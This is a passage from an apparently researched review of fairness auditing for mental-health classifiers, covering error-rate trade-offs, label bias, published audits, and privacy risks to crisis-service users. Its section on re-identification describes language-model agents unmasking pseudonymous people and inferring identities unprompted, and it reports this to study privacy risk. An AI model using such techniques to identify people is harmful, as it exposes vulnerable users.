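An auditor can also make fewer comparisons. *meval* lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes they combine, though this leaves the smallest groups unaudited. Privacy rules can also leave small groups unaudited. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* (Crowley, Parkin and colleagues, 2025) used a databank that required every reported result to cover at least five people. The study's 26,820 Welsh children were 89.5% White, so at most about 2,800 belonged to all other ethnic groups combined.

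If an audit passes any classifier that shows no statistically significant gap, a developer can pass by testing on very few people. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes fairness metrics, based on hypothesis tests, that encourage developers to gather more data.

### Why a classifier cannot satisfy every criterion

Suppose again that 40% of group B are depressed, compared with 20% of group A, and that the developer has improved the classifier so that both groups have a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10, which satisfies equalized odds. In group B, the classifier flags 68 of the 80 depressed people and 12 of the 120 others, so its PPV is 0.85. In group A the PPV is still 0.68, so a flagged person is less likely to be depressed than in group B.

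The developer could restore predictive parity by letting the classifier raise 32 false alarms in group B instead of 12. The PPV would fall to 0.68, but the FPR would rise to 0.27. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this trade-off, where p is the base rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, the equation gives them different FPRs. With the numbers above, the FPR is 0.25 × 0.47 × 0.85 = 0.10 for group A and 0.67 × 0.47 × 0.85 = 0.27 for group B.

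Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for classifiers that output probabilities. They require strict calibration, meaning that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the condition, and likewise for every other score. They also require both groups to have the same average score among people with the condition, and the same average score among people without it.

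A short calculation shows the conflict. Strict calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let y be the average score of depressed people and x that of everybody else. Then

Group A: 0.2 = 0.2y + 0.8x

Group B: 0.4 = 0.4y + 0.6x

Doubling the first equation gives 0.4 = 0.4y + 1.6x, which agrees with the second only if x = 0 and y = 1. Prediction would then have to be perfect, with every depressed person scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0. Otherwise, both equations can hold only if the groups have equal base rates, which makes the equations identical.

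Both papers discuss a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be rated high-risk. The tool's developer replied that its PPV was equal for both races. Both findings were correct because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so with equal PPVs the error rates could not also be equal. Chouldechova calculates that equalising the FPRs while keeping the PPVs equal would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend.

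Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that exact equality is rarely needed. They find that if differences of up to 5 percentage points are acceptable, many combinations of error rates nearly equalise false positive rates, true positive rates and positive predictive values across groups, provided the groups' base rates differ by less than about 20 points. This works best when base rates are near 50%, but the base rates in many mental-health tasks, such as finding suicidal thoughts in Supportiv's chats, are far from that. Bell and colleagues found no solution in one test where the groups' base rates were 4% and 11%.

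The experiments also test only whether a suitable set of people to flag exists, and a classifier may be unable to identify those people from their text. In the example with base rates of 20% and 40%, using the full margin in group B (a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.15) still leaves its PPV at 0.78, 10 points above group A's. A more accurate classifier would have more room to reduce this gap.

### Interpreting a gap and choosing a measure

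*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model that predicts as well as possible for each group will be calibrated but will generally have different true and false positive rates across groups. These rates can differ even when base rates are equal, if the condition shows itself differently in each group's data.

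Differences in severity could produce such a gap. Suppose the classifier finds 95% of severe cases and 45% of mild ones in both groups. If 80% of depressed people in group A have severe depression, but only 30% in group B do, the TPRs will be 0.85 and 0.60. Pfohl and colleagues recommend supplementing the plain comparison with a weighted one, in which the auditor reweights the whole population to resemble each group on a chosen variable. Weighting by severity would remove this gap. The developer would then know to work on mild cases, but the service would still be missing 40% of the depressed people in group B.

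The choice of measure therefore depends on what happens after a flag. Equal opportunity is a sensible first choice when a flag leads to an offer of help and the main danger is missing someone who needs it. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* uses it for this reason, and notes that PPV is harder to compare across groups because it depends on the base rate. FPR and PPV become more important if a flag can lead to a police visit, and calibration matters most when clinicians act on the score itself.

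Auditors can easily report several measures of a performance gap. *Preparing for the bedside*, a study of a postpartum depression model, used four. Ferrara and colleagues warn that an auditor can hide bias by publishing only the most favourable results, and urge auditors to report every measure they test.

### When the outcome label is wrong

Every criterion except demographic parity compares predictions with the outcome label. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers often acknowledge possible label bias but rarely measure it.

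In this example, both groups again have a base rate of 20%, and a new classifier finds 34 of the 40 recorded cases in group B, with 16 false alarms. Its TPR in group B is 0.85, its FPR 0.10, its PPV 0.68 and its flag rate 25%, all the same as in group A. In each group, 4% of unflagged people have recorded depression, so the classifier passes all five tests.

Now suppose that the questionnaire missed nobody in group A but missed another 16 depressed people in group B, none of whom the classifier flagged. Group B then has 56 actual cases, and the classifier finds 34 of them, or 61%. The audit reported no gap, but the true gap is 24 percentage points, almost as large as in the original example.

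The hidden cases could also be people the classifier flagged. If all 16 apparent false alarms were really depressed, the true TPR in group B would be 50 out of 56, or 89%, and the classifier would be slightly better for group B. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive general formulas for these lowest and highest possible values. They also show that hidden cases lower the TPR unless the classifier finds them at least as well as it finds recorded cases, which they consider unlikely in practice. It is especially unlikely if the developer trained the classifier on the same faulty labels.

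In a well-known case from general medicine, an algorithm selected patients for extra care. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, it used the cost of people's care as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less and the algorithm underestimated their needs. An audit that compared its predictions with costs could easily have missed this. The finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre.

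Label errors can make a fair classifier look unfair. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that random errors in the labels raise a model's measured error rate without necessarily making its predictions worse. If one group's labels contain more such errors, an audit may report a performance gap that does not exist.

An auditor can at least calculate how many hidden cases would change the conclusion. In the example, six unflagged cases among the 200 people in group B would lower its TPR to 0.74 and open a gap of 11 points. The recorded data can't show whether those six cases exist, so the auditor needs a second source, such as clinical interviews with some of the people whose questionnaires showed no depression.

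## What audits of depression and risk classifiers have found

Auditors of real classifiers rarely have data as complete as in the worked examples. Some had to guess people's gender and race. Others had reliable group labels but only a handful of people with the condition in the smallest group. The audits also use different measures and reach different conclusions about which groups fare worse.

Several report the F1 score, which combines the TPR with the positive predictive value (PPV):

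F1 = 2 × TPR × PPV / (TPR + PPV)

F1 ranges from 0, for a classifier that finds no cases, to 1, for a perfect classifier. Because F1 includes the PPV, it depends on the base rate. A classifier with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.76 in a group where 20% of people are depressed, but 0.85 in a group where 40% are. Two groups can therefore have different F1 scores even when the classifier satisfies equalized odds.

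### Twitter users with inferred gender and race

*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) was the first study to measure how depression classifiers trained on Twitter data perform for different genders and races. It used two existing datasets. CLPsych contains 475 people who had tweeted about a depression diagnosis and 475 comparison users. Multitask, which includes part of CLPsych, has 1,400 people in each group.

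The datasets' creators had removed or obscured all identifying details, so the auditors had to infer gender and race. They tried three methods:

- A model guessed each person's gender and race from the words in their tweets, and the researchers kept only people for whom it was more than 95% confident. In tests without this filter, such models were right about 83% of the time for gender and 82% for race.
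- The researchers kept everyone but split each person's tweets into two pools, using one to guess demographics and the other to predict depression. This prevented the same tweets from influencing both.
- With permission from CLPsych's creators, the researchers recovered the names of 622 users and guessed gender and race from those. This undid the anonymisation for part of the dataset.

The methods gave different estimates of who was in the data. Estimates based on tweets suggested that the datasets had too many women and White people compared with the expected population of depressed Twitter users, while those based on names suggested that CLPsych had too many men and Black people. All three methods found too few Hispanic people. Depression classifiers tended to do worse for people of colour whichever method was used to infer demographics, although errors in the inferred demographics can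 distort the measured gap.

The main results use the first method. The researchers merged Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one group because there were so few of each. They then trained a simple classifier 100 times on random samples of users and averaged the F1 scores. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment whose training data had equal numbers of users from all four groups.

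| Group | CLPsych | Multitask | Multitask, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the classifiers perform worse on people of colour. In each dataset, that is true of only one group, and the group differs between datasets. Women of colour had by far the lowest score in CLPsych and the highest in Multitask, even though the datasets overlap. The reported margins of error are mostly below 0.02, but they describe the average over 100 retrained models. They don't show how much the scores would change with a different sample of people, which matters more for a group this small.

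The audit also reports average differences in equal opportunity of 0.25 for CLPsych and 0.18 for Multitask. The paper describes equal opportunity as equalising only the false positive rate, but the standard definition uses the true positive rate, so these figures could describe differences in either false alarms or missed cases.

### What balancing the data achieved

Equalising the group sizes in the training data raised the F1 score for men of colour by 0.03, but the gap narrowed mainly because the classifier became worse for everyone else. The score for White women fell by 0.15. Part of this decline probably came from having a smaller training set, since the researchers could equalise the groups only by leaving out members of the larger ones.

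The researchers also tried a milder adjustment, matching the training data to each of two American surveys of how common depression is in each group. This helped men of colour, the worst-off group, more than using equal groups did. Their F1 score rose to 0.54 with one survey and 0.56 with the other, while the scores for both White groups fell to about 0.75. But the average equal opportunity difference barely changed, whereas equal groups gave the best fairness score, reducing the difference from 0.18 to 0.12.

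In another experiment, the researchers gradually enlarged the training set, starting with equal numbers from each group. Error rates were higher for people of colour even when every group supplied the same amount of data. But scores for the smaller groups kept improving after all their members had been added, so the classifier was learning something useful about them from other groups' tweets.

Differences in language may explain some of what remains. Depressed users generally used more first-person pronouns than comparison users, but this was not true of people of colour in CLPsych or men of colour in Multitask. Rai and colleagues later found a similar pattern among Black Facebook users. Pronouns can't be the whole explanation, because F1 was still 0.76 for men of colour in CLPsych, who didn't show this difference.

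### Three depressed people in a group

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interview transcripts with PHQ-8 scores. The dataset records gender and race, so the researchers did not have to guess them. After exclusions, the gender analysis covered 186 people, including 23 depressed women and 19 depressed men.

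The first model was a fine-tuned version of Mental-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text about mental health. It identified 53% of the depressed women and 39% of the depressed men. By race, it identified 71% of the depressed White participants, 46% of the depressed African American participants and 0% of the depressed Hispanic participants.

The TPR of zero for Hispanic participants is based on only three depressed people out of 28. The Wilson interval for zero out of three runs from 0% to 56%. If the true TPR were 0.71, the model would miss all three only about 2.5% of the time, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap with White participants. But three cases are too few to tell whether the model never detects depression in Hispanic people or detects half of the cases.

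The researchers also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, with one, three or five labelled examples. With one example and plain instructions, it found 81% of the depressed women and 74% of the depressed men, a gap of 7 percentage points instead of 14. With three examples the figures were 71% and 73%, so the gap almost disappeared, partly because the model found fewer of the women.

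The paper's "equalized odds" score is 1 minus the difference in true positive rate, so it measures only equal opportunity. The false positive rate can be calculated from the reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the specificity. With one example, GPT-4o-mini flagged about 36% of the men who were not depressed and 23% of the women who were not depressed. This 13-point gap does not affect the score, which was 0.93 out of 1.

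Racial gaps persisted in a different form, with GPT-4o-mini most accurate for African American participants (balanced accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for Hispanic and 0.66 for White participants). Neither more examples nor instructions to treat everyone equally and avoid stereotypes consistently narrowed the gaps.

Those instructions did seem to narrow the gender gap in TPR, from 7 points to 3, when the model had one example. Junias and colleagues say the gap was statistically significant without the instructions, but their table gives a p-value of 0.07. Their tests also compare 20 repeated runs on largely the same participants. Repeating a run shows how much the model's answers vary but adds no new people, so even the very small p-values elsewhere in the paper are weak evidence about women and men in general.

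### Closing a gap by flagging almost everyone

Junias and colleagues also tried to reduce Mental-RoBERTa's bias by changing its loss, the number that training is designed to minimise. The loss is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the correct answers. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples.

The first alternative, worst-group loss, uses only the group for which the model is currently doing worst. If L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the average losses of three groups, training minimises

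max(L₁, L₂, L₃)

The second, fairness-regularised loss, keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for the largest difference between any two groups:

ordinary loss + λ × (largest group loss − smallest group loss)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A model can reduce the penalty by improving for the worst-off group, but also by getting worse for the best-off group. Getting worse for the best-off group does not reduce worst-group loss.

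The next table shows the results by race. The FPRs again follow from the reported balanced accuracy.

| Training | African American: TPR, FPR | Hispanic: TPR, FPR | White: TPR, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.46, 0.04 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.71, 0.20 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.74, 0.29 | 0.88, 0.31 | 0.63, 0.33 |
| Fairness-regularised loss | 0.98, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.84 | 0.98, 0.84 |

The model trained with the regularised loss had "equalized odds" scores of 0.98 for Hispanic and White participants and 0.996 for African American and White participants. Flagging everyone would give a perfect score of 1, and the model flagged nearly everyone, including about 84% of the people who were not depressed. Of the Hispanic participants it flagged, 12% were depressed, barely more than the 11% among all Hispanic participants.

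The researchers' choice of λ may have contributed. They tried five values and kept the one with the smallest gap on their own score, and a model can do well on that score by flagging everybody. Standard equalized odds would not have exposed the problem either, because the false positive rates are also nearly equal. Only reporting the error rates themselves reveals it.

Worst-group loss produced a more useful classifier. It found many more cases among African American and Hispanic participants, but it also raised more false alarms in every group and had a lower TPR for White participants. The evidence for the Hispanic group still comes from the same three depressed participants.

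### Five language models and 555 interviews

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent audit, tested language models against clinical diagnoses. It used interviews in which 555 adults talked about stressful experiences, coping and support, without being asked directly about symptoms. Trained clinicians separately assessed each participant with the SCID, a structured diagnostic interview, and found depression in 81. Five language models then answered yes or no for each condition, without any labelled examples.

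For depression, all five were more accurate for men than for women:

| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because depression was uncommon in the sample. A program that predicted no depression for everyone would be right for 85% of the participants, about as often as the best two models. It would also be more accurate for whichever gender had less depression.

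The same can happen with a real classifier. Suppose it has a TPR of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.05 for both genders, and that 10% of the men and 20% of the women are depressed. Its accuracy would be 0.895 for men and 0.84 for women, a gap slightly larger than GPT-5 Mini's. Depression is almost twice as common in women as in men in American surveys, so such a difference in the sample is plausible. That difference is less likely to explain all of LLaMA 3's 17-point gap. The published breakdown by sex gives only accuracy, so readers can't tell whether the models missed a larger share of depressed women.

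Zhu and colleagues report no consistent disadvantage by race across all the conditions. For depression, however, all five models were 3 to 8 percentage points more accurate for White participants. None of these gaps is statistically significant by the formula for independent groups, because the study had only about 120 non-White participants. The agreement among the five models adds little evidence of a real gap, since they all processed the same transcripts. Some of the gaps for anxiety were larger. DeepSeek was right for 63% of White and 48% of non-White participants, and GPT-5 Mini for 69% and 56%, while GPT-4.1 Mini was right for 71% of both.

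The audit also suggests a way such gaps could arise. GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations mentioned more symptoms on average when it missed a case of anxiety than when it found one, but also more signs of coping, normal functioning and support from others. If people in one group talk more about family support or carrying on with work, a model that treats such remarks as evidence of good health may miss more cases in that group. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether this pattern differed between groups, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

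### Opposite results for anorexia

Two audits of anorexia detection reached opposite conclusions about gender. *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa* (Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues, 2023) used Spanish-language tweets from 177 people with signs of anorexia and 326 comparison users. A model inferred the users' gender from their names, profile descriptions and pictures. The main classifier missed 13.6% of the women with signs of anorexia (about 17 of 127) but only 1.2% of the men (at most one of 50).

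Women made up 72% of the cases, so a shortage of women can't explain the gap. Solans Noguero and colleagues suggest that women often discuss diets and their bodies whether or not they have an eating disorder, which makes the cases harder to distinguish. Men without anorexia rarely mention these subjects, so a man who mentions them stands out. The human experts who labelled the tweets seem to have had the same difficulty. Measured against the majority decision, four of the five did better on men's accounts. The labels on women's accounts may therefore contain more errors, which would exaggerate the classifier's gap.

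Training a separate model for each gender widened the gap. Reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence than others, reduced the share of women missed from 13.6% to 11.1% but increased the share of men missed from 1.2% to 4.0%. Another method, which altered the input data, raised the share of women missed to 15.4%.

In *Personality Traits and Demographics Analysis in Online Mental Health Discourse*, Aragón, Fernandez-Pichel and Losada (2026) audited systems that research teams had entered in eRisk, a series of competitions to detect mental-health risks from people's Reddit posts. The cases were users who had written that a professional had diagnosed them. The auditors inferred gender and age from the posts, using models trained on other Reddit users. The systems had higher F1 scores for women when detecting anorexia and self-harm, and for men when detecting gambling addiction.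 Older users were generally harder to detect. The audit did not cover the depression systems.

The make-up of the comparison groups probably explains the disagreement. In the eRisk anorexia data, the inferred labels make 76% of the cases female but only 9% of the comparison users. About half of the women in the collection therefore had anorexia, compared with 3% of the men, so a classifier could improve its results by associating language typical of women with anorexia. This would help it find women with the condition but cause it to miss men. In the Spanish data, women made up almost half of the comparison users, and some of those users had also tweeted about anorexia, so language typical of women was a much weaker sign of the condition.

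The choice of measure could also have produced the eRisk result. Aragón and colleagues divided the cases by gender before calculating F1, but they do not explain how they counted false alarms among the comparison users. The collection has about 102 women and 32 men with anorexia. Suppose a system finds 80% of each group and raises 30 false alarms. If the auditor counts all 30 against each gender, the F1 score is 0.76 for women and 0.58 for men, despite equal TPRs. This method always favors the larger group, and the systems did score better for the larger gender in all three tasks. Reporting the TPR for each gender would have shown whether the measure produced the gap.

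### An audit that found no significant unfairness

Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, recorded video interviews with 73 people, 51 of whom had a mental-health condition according to a clinical team. They trained classifiers on facial expressions, voice, heart rate estimated from the video, and language. The summary's finding of no statistically significant unfairness refers only to the composition of the dataset, meaning that the share of people with a condition did not differ significantly between demographic groups.

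A sample this small could have hidden large differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% level, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors wide. If half of the 73 participants belonged to each of two groups, and 70% had a condition overall, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect would be

2.8 × √(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/36 + 1/37)) ≈ 0.30

The test could therefore easily have missed a difference between 60% in one group and 80% in the other. If the 51 people who had a condition were divided as evenly as possible and the average TPR were 0.8, the smallest reliably detectable gap in a classifier's TPR would be 0.31. For the FPR, which depends on only 22 people, it would be almost 0.5. Uneven groups would make all these figures larger. The researchers left the two Hispanic and two non-binary participants out of the relevant comparisons because those groups were too small.

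Across all the classifiers, F1 scores were higher for men than for women, for older than for younger people, and for White participants than for Asian and Black participants. Classifiers that used text embeddings from the language model LLaMA-65B were reasonably even across gender, age and education, but did worse for the non-White groups. Jiang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for these results, but the tests appear to use scores from 100 repeated splits of the same people, so they have the same weakness as Junias and colleagues' tests. The differences describe these participants well but may not hold for other people.

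The team then chose a separate decision threshold for each demographic group to bring the error rates closer together. This improved the equalized odds ratio but lowered F1 scores by 0.06 on average. Applying these thresholds requires knowing each person's group when classifying them, so a service that doesn't collect demographic information can't use the method.

*Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults*, a later study with a similar design, also found large gaps. Its best classifier for negative emotions, which used voice recordings, had an equalized odds ratio of 0.11 for sex, where 1 would mean equal error rates. Mitigation raised the ratios for all the demographic attributes only to around 0.35.

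### Why the direction of the gap varies

The table shows which groups fared worse in each audit. Where researchers tested several conditions, it names the relevant one.

| Audit | Worse result by gender | Worse result by race | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues, CLPsych | Women of colour | Women of colour | F1 |
| Aguirre and colleagues, Multitask | Men of colour | Men of colour | F1 |
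| Junias and colleagues, Mental-RoBERTa | Men | African American and Hispanic participants | TPR |
| Junias and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Men | White and Hispanic participants | Balanced accuracy |
| Zhu and colleagues, depression | Women | Non-White participants | Accuracy |
| Solans Noguero and colleagues, anorexia | Women | Not tested | TPR |
| Aragón and colleagues, anorexia and self-harm | Men | Not tested | F1 |
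| Jiang and colleagues, any condition | Women | Asian and Black participants | F1 |

Some of these disagreements arise because the studies use different measures. Mental-RoBERTa correctly identified a larger share of depressed women than of depressed men, but its overall accuracy, calculated from its error rates and the share of each gender that was depressed, was higher for men (84%) than for women (82%). This is because its false-positive rate was slightly lower for men and a smaller share of the men were depressed. The same kind of classifier could therefore produce both Junias and colleagues' finding that men fare worse and Zhu and colleagues' finding that women do.

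Differences between groups also depend on the model. On the same transcripts, Mental-RoBERTa found fewer cases among African American participants than among White participants, while GPT-4o-mini had its best balanced accuracy for African American participants. Mental-RoBERTa was trained to recognise depression on a dataset with only nine depressed African Americans. GPT-4o-mini received at most five examples and relied mostly on its earlier training, so the make-up of the dataset influenced it less. Using audio instead of text made less difference in one case. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) used the audio of the DAIC-WOZ interviews, and its classifier also did worse for men, with an F1 of 0.58 compared with 0.64 for women.

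Chance probably accounts for some of the rest. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) compares four versions of one model on groups as small as six women under 30. The average penalty for errors on these six ranged from 0.67 to 1.03 across versions. The paper warns that such differences may reflect poor statistics rather than real behaviour.

The most consistent differences are by race. Most of the audits that tested for them found lower performance for at least one non-White group, though GPT-4o-mini's results for African American participants are an exception. For gender, some results show lower performance for men and others for women, even within a single condition. A crisis service therefore can't infer from these audits whether its own classifier misses more men or more women. It would have to measure the gap on its own users, with its own group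 labels.

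## What anonymity gives to respondents

A service that wants to audit its classifier could ask users for their gender, age and race and store the answers with their chats. Many services don't, because they believe people are more honest and more willing to ask for help when nobody can trace what they say. If they are right, collecting these group labels could make the outcome labels, which an audit also needs, less reliable.

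### Experiments on candour

US soldiers returning from Iraq or Afghanistan had to complete a health assessment under their own names, covering depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and suicidal thoughts. In a study published in 2011, Christopher Warner and his colleagues compared one brigade's answers with those from an anonymous survey that used the same screening questions at the same time. Of the 2,500 soldiers they invited, 1,712 took part. According to Fox News, soldiers were two to four times as likely to report problems, and to say they wanted help with them, on the anonymous survey.

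Soldiers with problems may have been more willing to fill in the anonymous form, but this can't explain the whole difference between the two forms. Even if none of the 788 soldiers who declined had any problems, counting them would only reduce a twofold difference to about 1.4-fold and a fourfold one to 2.7-fold, assuming the invited soldiers were typical of the brigade. Among those who screened positive for depression or PTSD, 20% said they were uncomfortable answering the official form honestly. A twofold difference implies that the official form missed half of the cases, so the discomfort soldiers admitted to explains only part of the difference.

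A British experiment found a smaller effect. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, surveyed 611 military personnel in Iraq and gave every second person a form that asked for their name, date of birth and service number. Probable PTSD appeared in 4.8% of the anonymous group (15 people) and 1.7% of the named group (5 people). With so few cases, the odds ratio of 3.1 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.6).

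For common mental disorders, such as depression and anxiety, the rates were 22.9% among anonymous respondents and 18.1% among named ones, a difference that is not statistically significant. But the experiment doesn't show that names made no difference, because the confidence interval runs from about 2 percentage points higher among named respondents to 11 points higher among anonymous ones.

The clearest null result comes from a school in Lima, where Merino-Soto, Copez-Lonzoy and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned classrooms to complete a short depression questionnaire with or without names (*Effects of Anonymity versus Examinee Name on a Measure of Depressive Symptoms*). On a scale that goes up to 20, the 100 anonymous pupils averaged 2.98 and the 89 named pupils averaged 2.90. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.7 points, or somewhat more because pupils in the same class tend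 to be alike, so a large average effect is unlikely in this school. Fear and colleagues also cite earlier surveys in which anonymity increased reports of eating disorder symptoms but not of low mood after childbirth.

Anonymity may matter most when a named answer has consequences. The American form was meant to find soldiers who needed treatment, whereas the British researchers promised that commanders would not see the answers and that nobody would be referred for care. The Lima pupils were answering a research questionnaire. These studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

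Another possibility is that people exaggerate on anonymous forms. Fear and colleagues consider this less likely because respondents had nothing obvious to gain. Nevin (2009) checked named forms against the medical records of 15,195 US service members sent to Afghanistan and found that the forms did not reliably show who had a recent mental-health diagnosis. This supports the view that people under-report on named forms, although the study had no anonymous group for comparison.

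Like missed diagnoses, under-reporting can hide a performance gap if it is more common in one group than in another.

### Who has the most to lose

Warner told Fox News that soldiers worry about their careers and how others will see them. In Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*, an interviewee pointed out that a separate waiting room for mental-health patients gives away the diagnosis of any soldier sitting in it. In the British experiment, about 41% of both the anonymous and named groups said that seeking help would affect their career, but 47% of the anonymous group admitted to a fear of seeming weak, compared with 34% of the named group.

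Civilian employees can have similar worries. *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among Health Care Trainees, Staff and Faculty* describes a screening programme at the University of California San Diego that asked 5,898 doctors, nurses, students and other staff about depression and suicidal thoughts. The programme made the demographic questions optional to reassure people concerned about their anonymity.

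A teenager may fear how a parent would react, and if the teenager is gay or transgender, a leaked chat could reveal that as well as the depression. Migrants without secure legal status may fear that a record will reach the immigration authorities.

Many of these people use the services that most need auditing. According to *Engagement With Crisis Text Line Among Subgroups of Users Who Reported Suicidality*, about 75% of Crisis Text Line's users were under 25. Among texters, 19% identified as Latinx or Hispanic and 6% as Native American, two groups that have been less likely than White Americans to call hotlines. But about 92% of the demographic data were missing from the conversations studied, so an auditor could say little about how well the service's classifier worked for any of these groups.

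Groups with more reason to be cautious may also have a greater need for help. In their study of the Sona chatbot, Glasner and colleagues found that 27% of participants with no more than a high-school education reported some thoughts of death or self-harm on the PHQ-9, compared with 6% of those with a postgraduate education. The odds of reporting such thoughts were 1.7 times as high for non-White participants as for White participants, and were higher for younger people.

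### How three answers can identify one person

Suppose a workplace with 100 employees runs a depression survey that asks for gender, age band and ethnic group but not names. The table shows how many employees fit each combination of answers.

| | Under 30 | 30–44 | 45–59 | 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 11 | 17 | 14 | 4 |
| White men | 7 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Asian women | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
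| Asian men | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Black women | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Black men | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Seven employees each have a combination of demographic traits that no one else in the survey shares, so a manager who knows the staff could identify their questionnaires. All seven are Asian or Black, so the survey exposes 7 of the 23 non-White employees and none of the 77 White employees.

A common safeguard is to report results only for groups of at least five. Here that would leave six combinations, all of them White. Every Asian and Black employee would be missing from the detailed results, along with seven White employees over 60.

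Leaving out the age question would help, since the smallest group would then be the three Black men. But if all three reported severe depression, the manager would learn this about each of them without knowing which form was whose.

More precise answers single out people in much larger populations. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders make about 58,000 combinations, so most people in a zip code with 10,000 residents have a unique combination. Replacing the birth date with four age bands would leave only eight combinations.

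### Identifying people from what they write

A chat is not anonymous if its text identifies the author, even if no demographic questions were asked. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that a single exchange exposed an average of 33% of a user's personal profile by a strict measure and 41% by a looser one. All but one of the conversations revealed at least one sensitive mental-health attribute. Users with less severe distress were also at risk.

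Such details can sometimes reveal a person's name. Lermen and colleagues tested language models with web access on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, after removing direct identifiers from their profiles. The system named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. These people were easier to find than most because the researchers had chosen users who publicly linked their forum account to their LinkedIn page.

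More realistic tests used interviews with 125 scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and published. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports an attempt on 24 of the interviews that identified 6 people. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the scientists in 33 interviews that discussed past research. They identified 9, or about 7% of the full set of 125, but judged the matches by hand and could not fully verify them.

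Neither test involved crisis chats. A stranger would probably identify fewer texters than scientists, because scientists' published projects are on public record and a teenager's break-up usually isn't. But a parent or classmate who read the chat might recognise the writer without searching the web.

Crisis Text Line says in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* that it removes names, addresses, cities, zip codes and other identifiers from its data. The events and relationships that people describe remain, and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) considers this a serious weakness of methods that only remove identifiers. Writing style can also identify people. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) used it to match news articles to their authors with high accuracy. An auditor who uses a language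 model could also expose someone by accident. *AgentDoxx* (2026) cites research in which language models inferred identities during ordinary analysis without being told to.

Rewriting the text reduces the risk that someone will recognise the patient. *Anonpsy* (2026) compared two ways of rewriting psychiatric case narratives. Raters scored the results from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly recognise the patient. Rewrites by a language model alone averaged 2.8, while those by the paper's own method averaged 1.5. But rewriting may remove the differences in wording that cause a classifier to make more mistakes for one group, so an audit of rewritten chats could miss a gap in the originals.

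### Crisis Text Line's data and Loris

People also have to trust that a service will keep its promises. In 2016 and early 2017, Crisis Text Line told researchers on its website that it would never share conversation data for commercial use. Reierson, a former volunteer who campaigns for changes at the organisation, reports in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (2024) that this promise had disappeared by the end of July 2017. In January 2018, Crisis Text Line licensed de-identified conversations to Loris.ai, a for-profit company that had the same chief executive and planned to build customer-service software.

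Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended it within days. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, the organization said it had asked Loris to delete the data and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. It also stressed that the data had been "anonymized and scrubbed".

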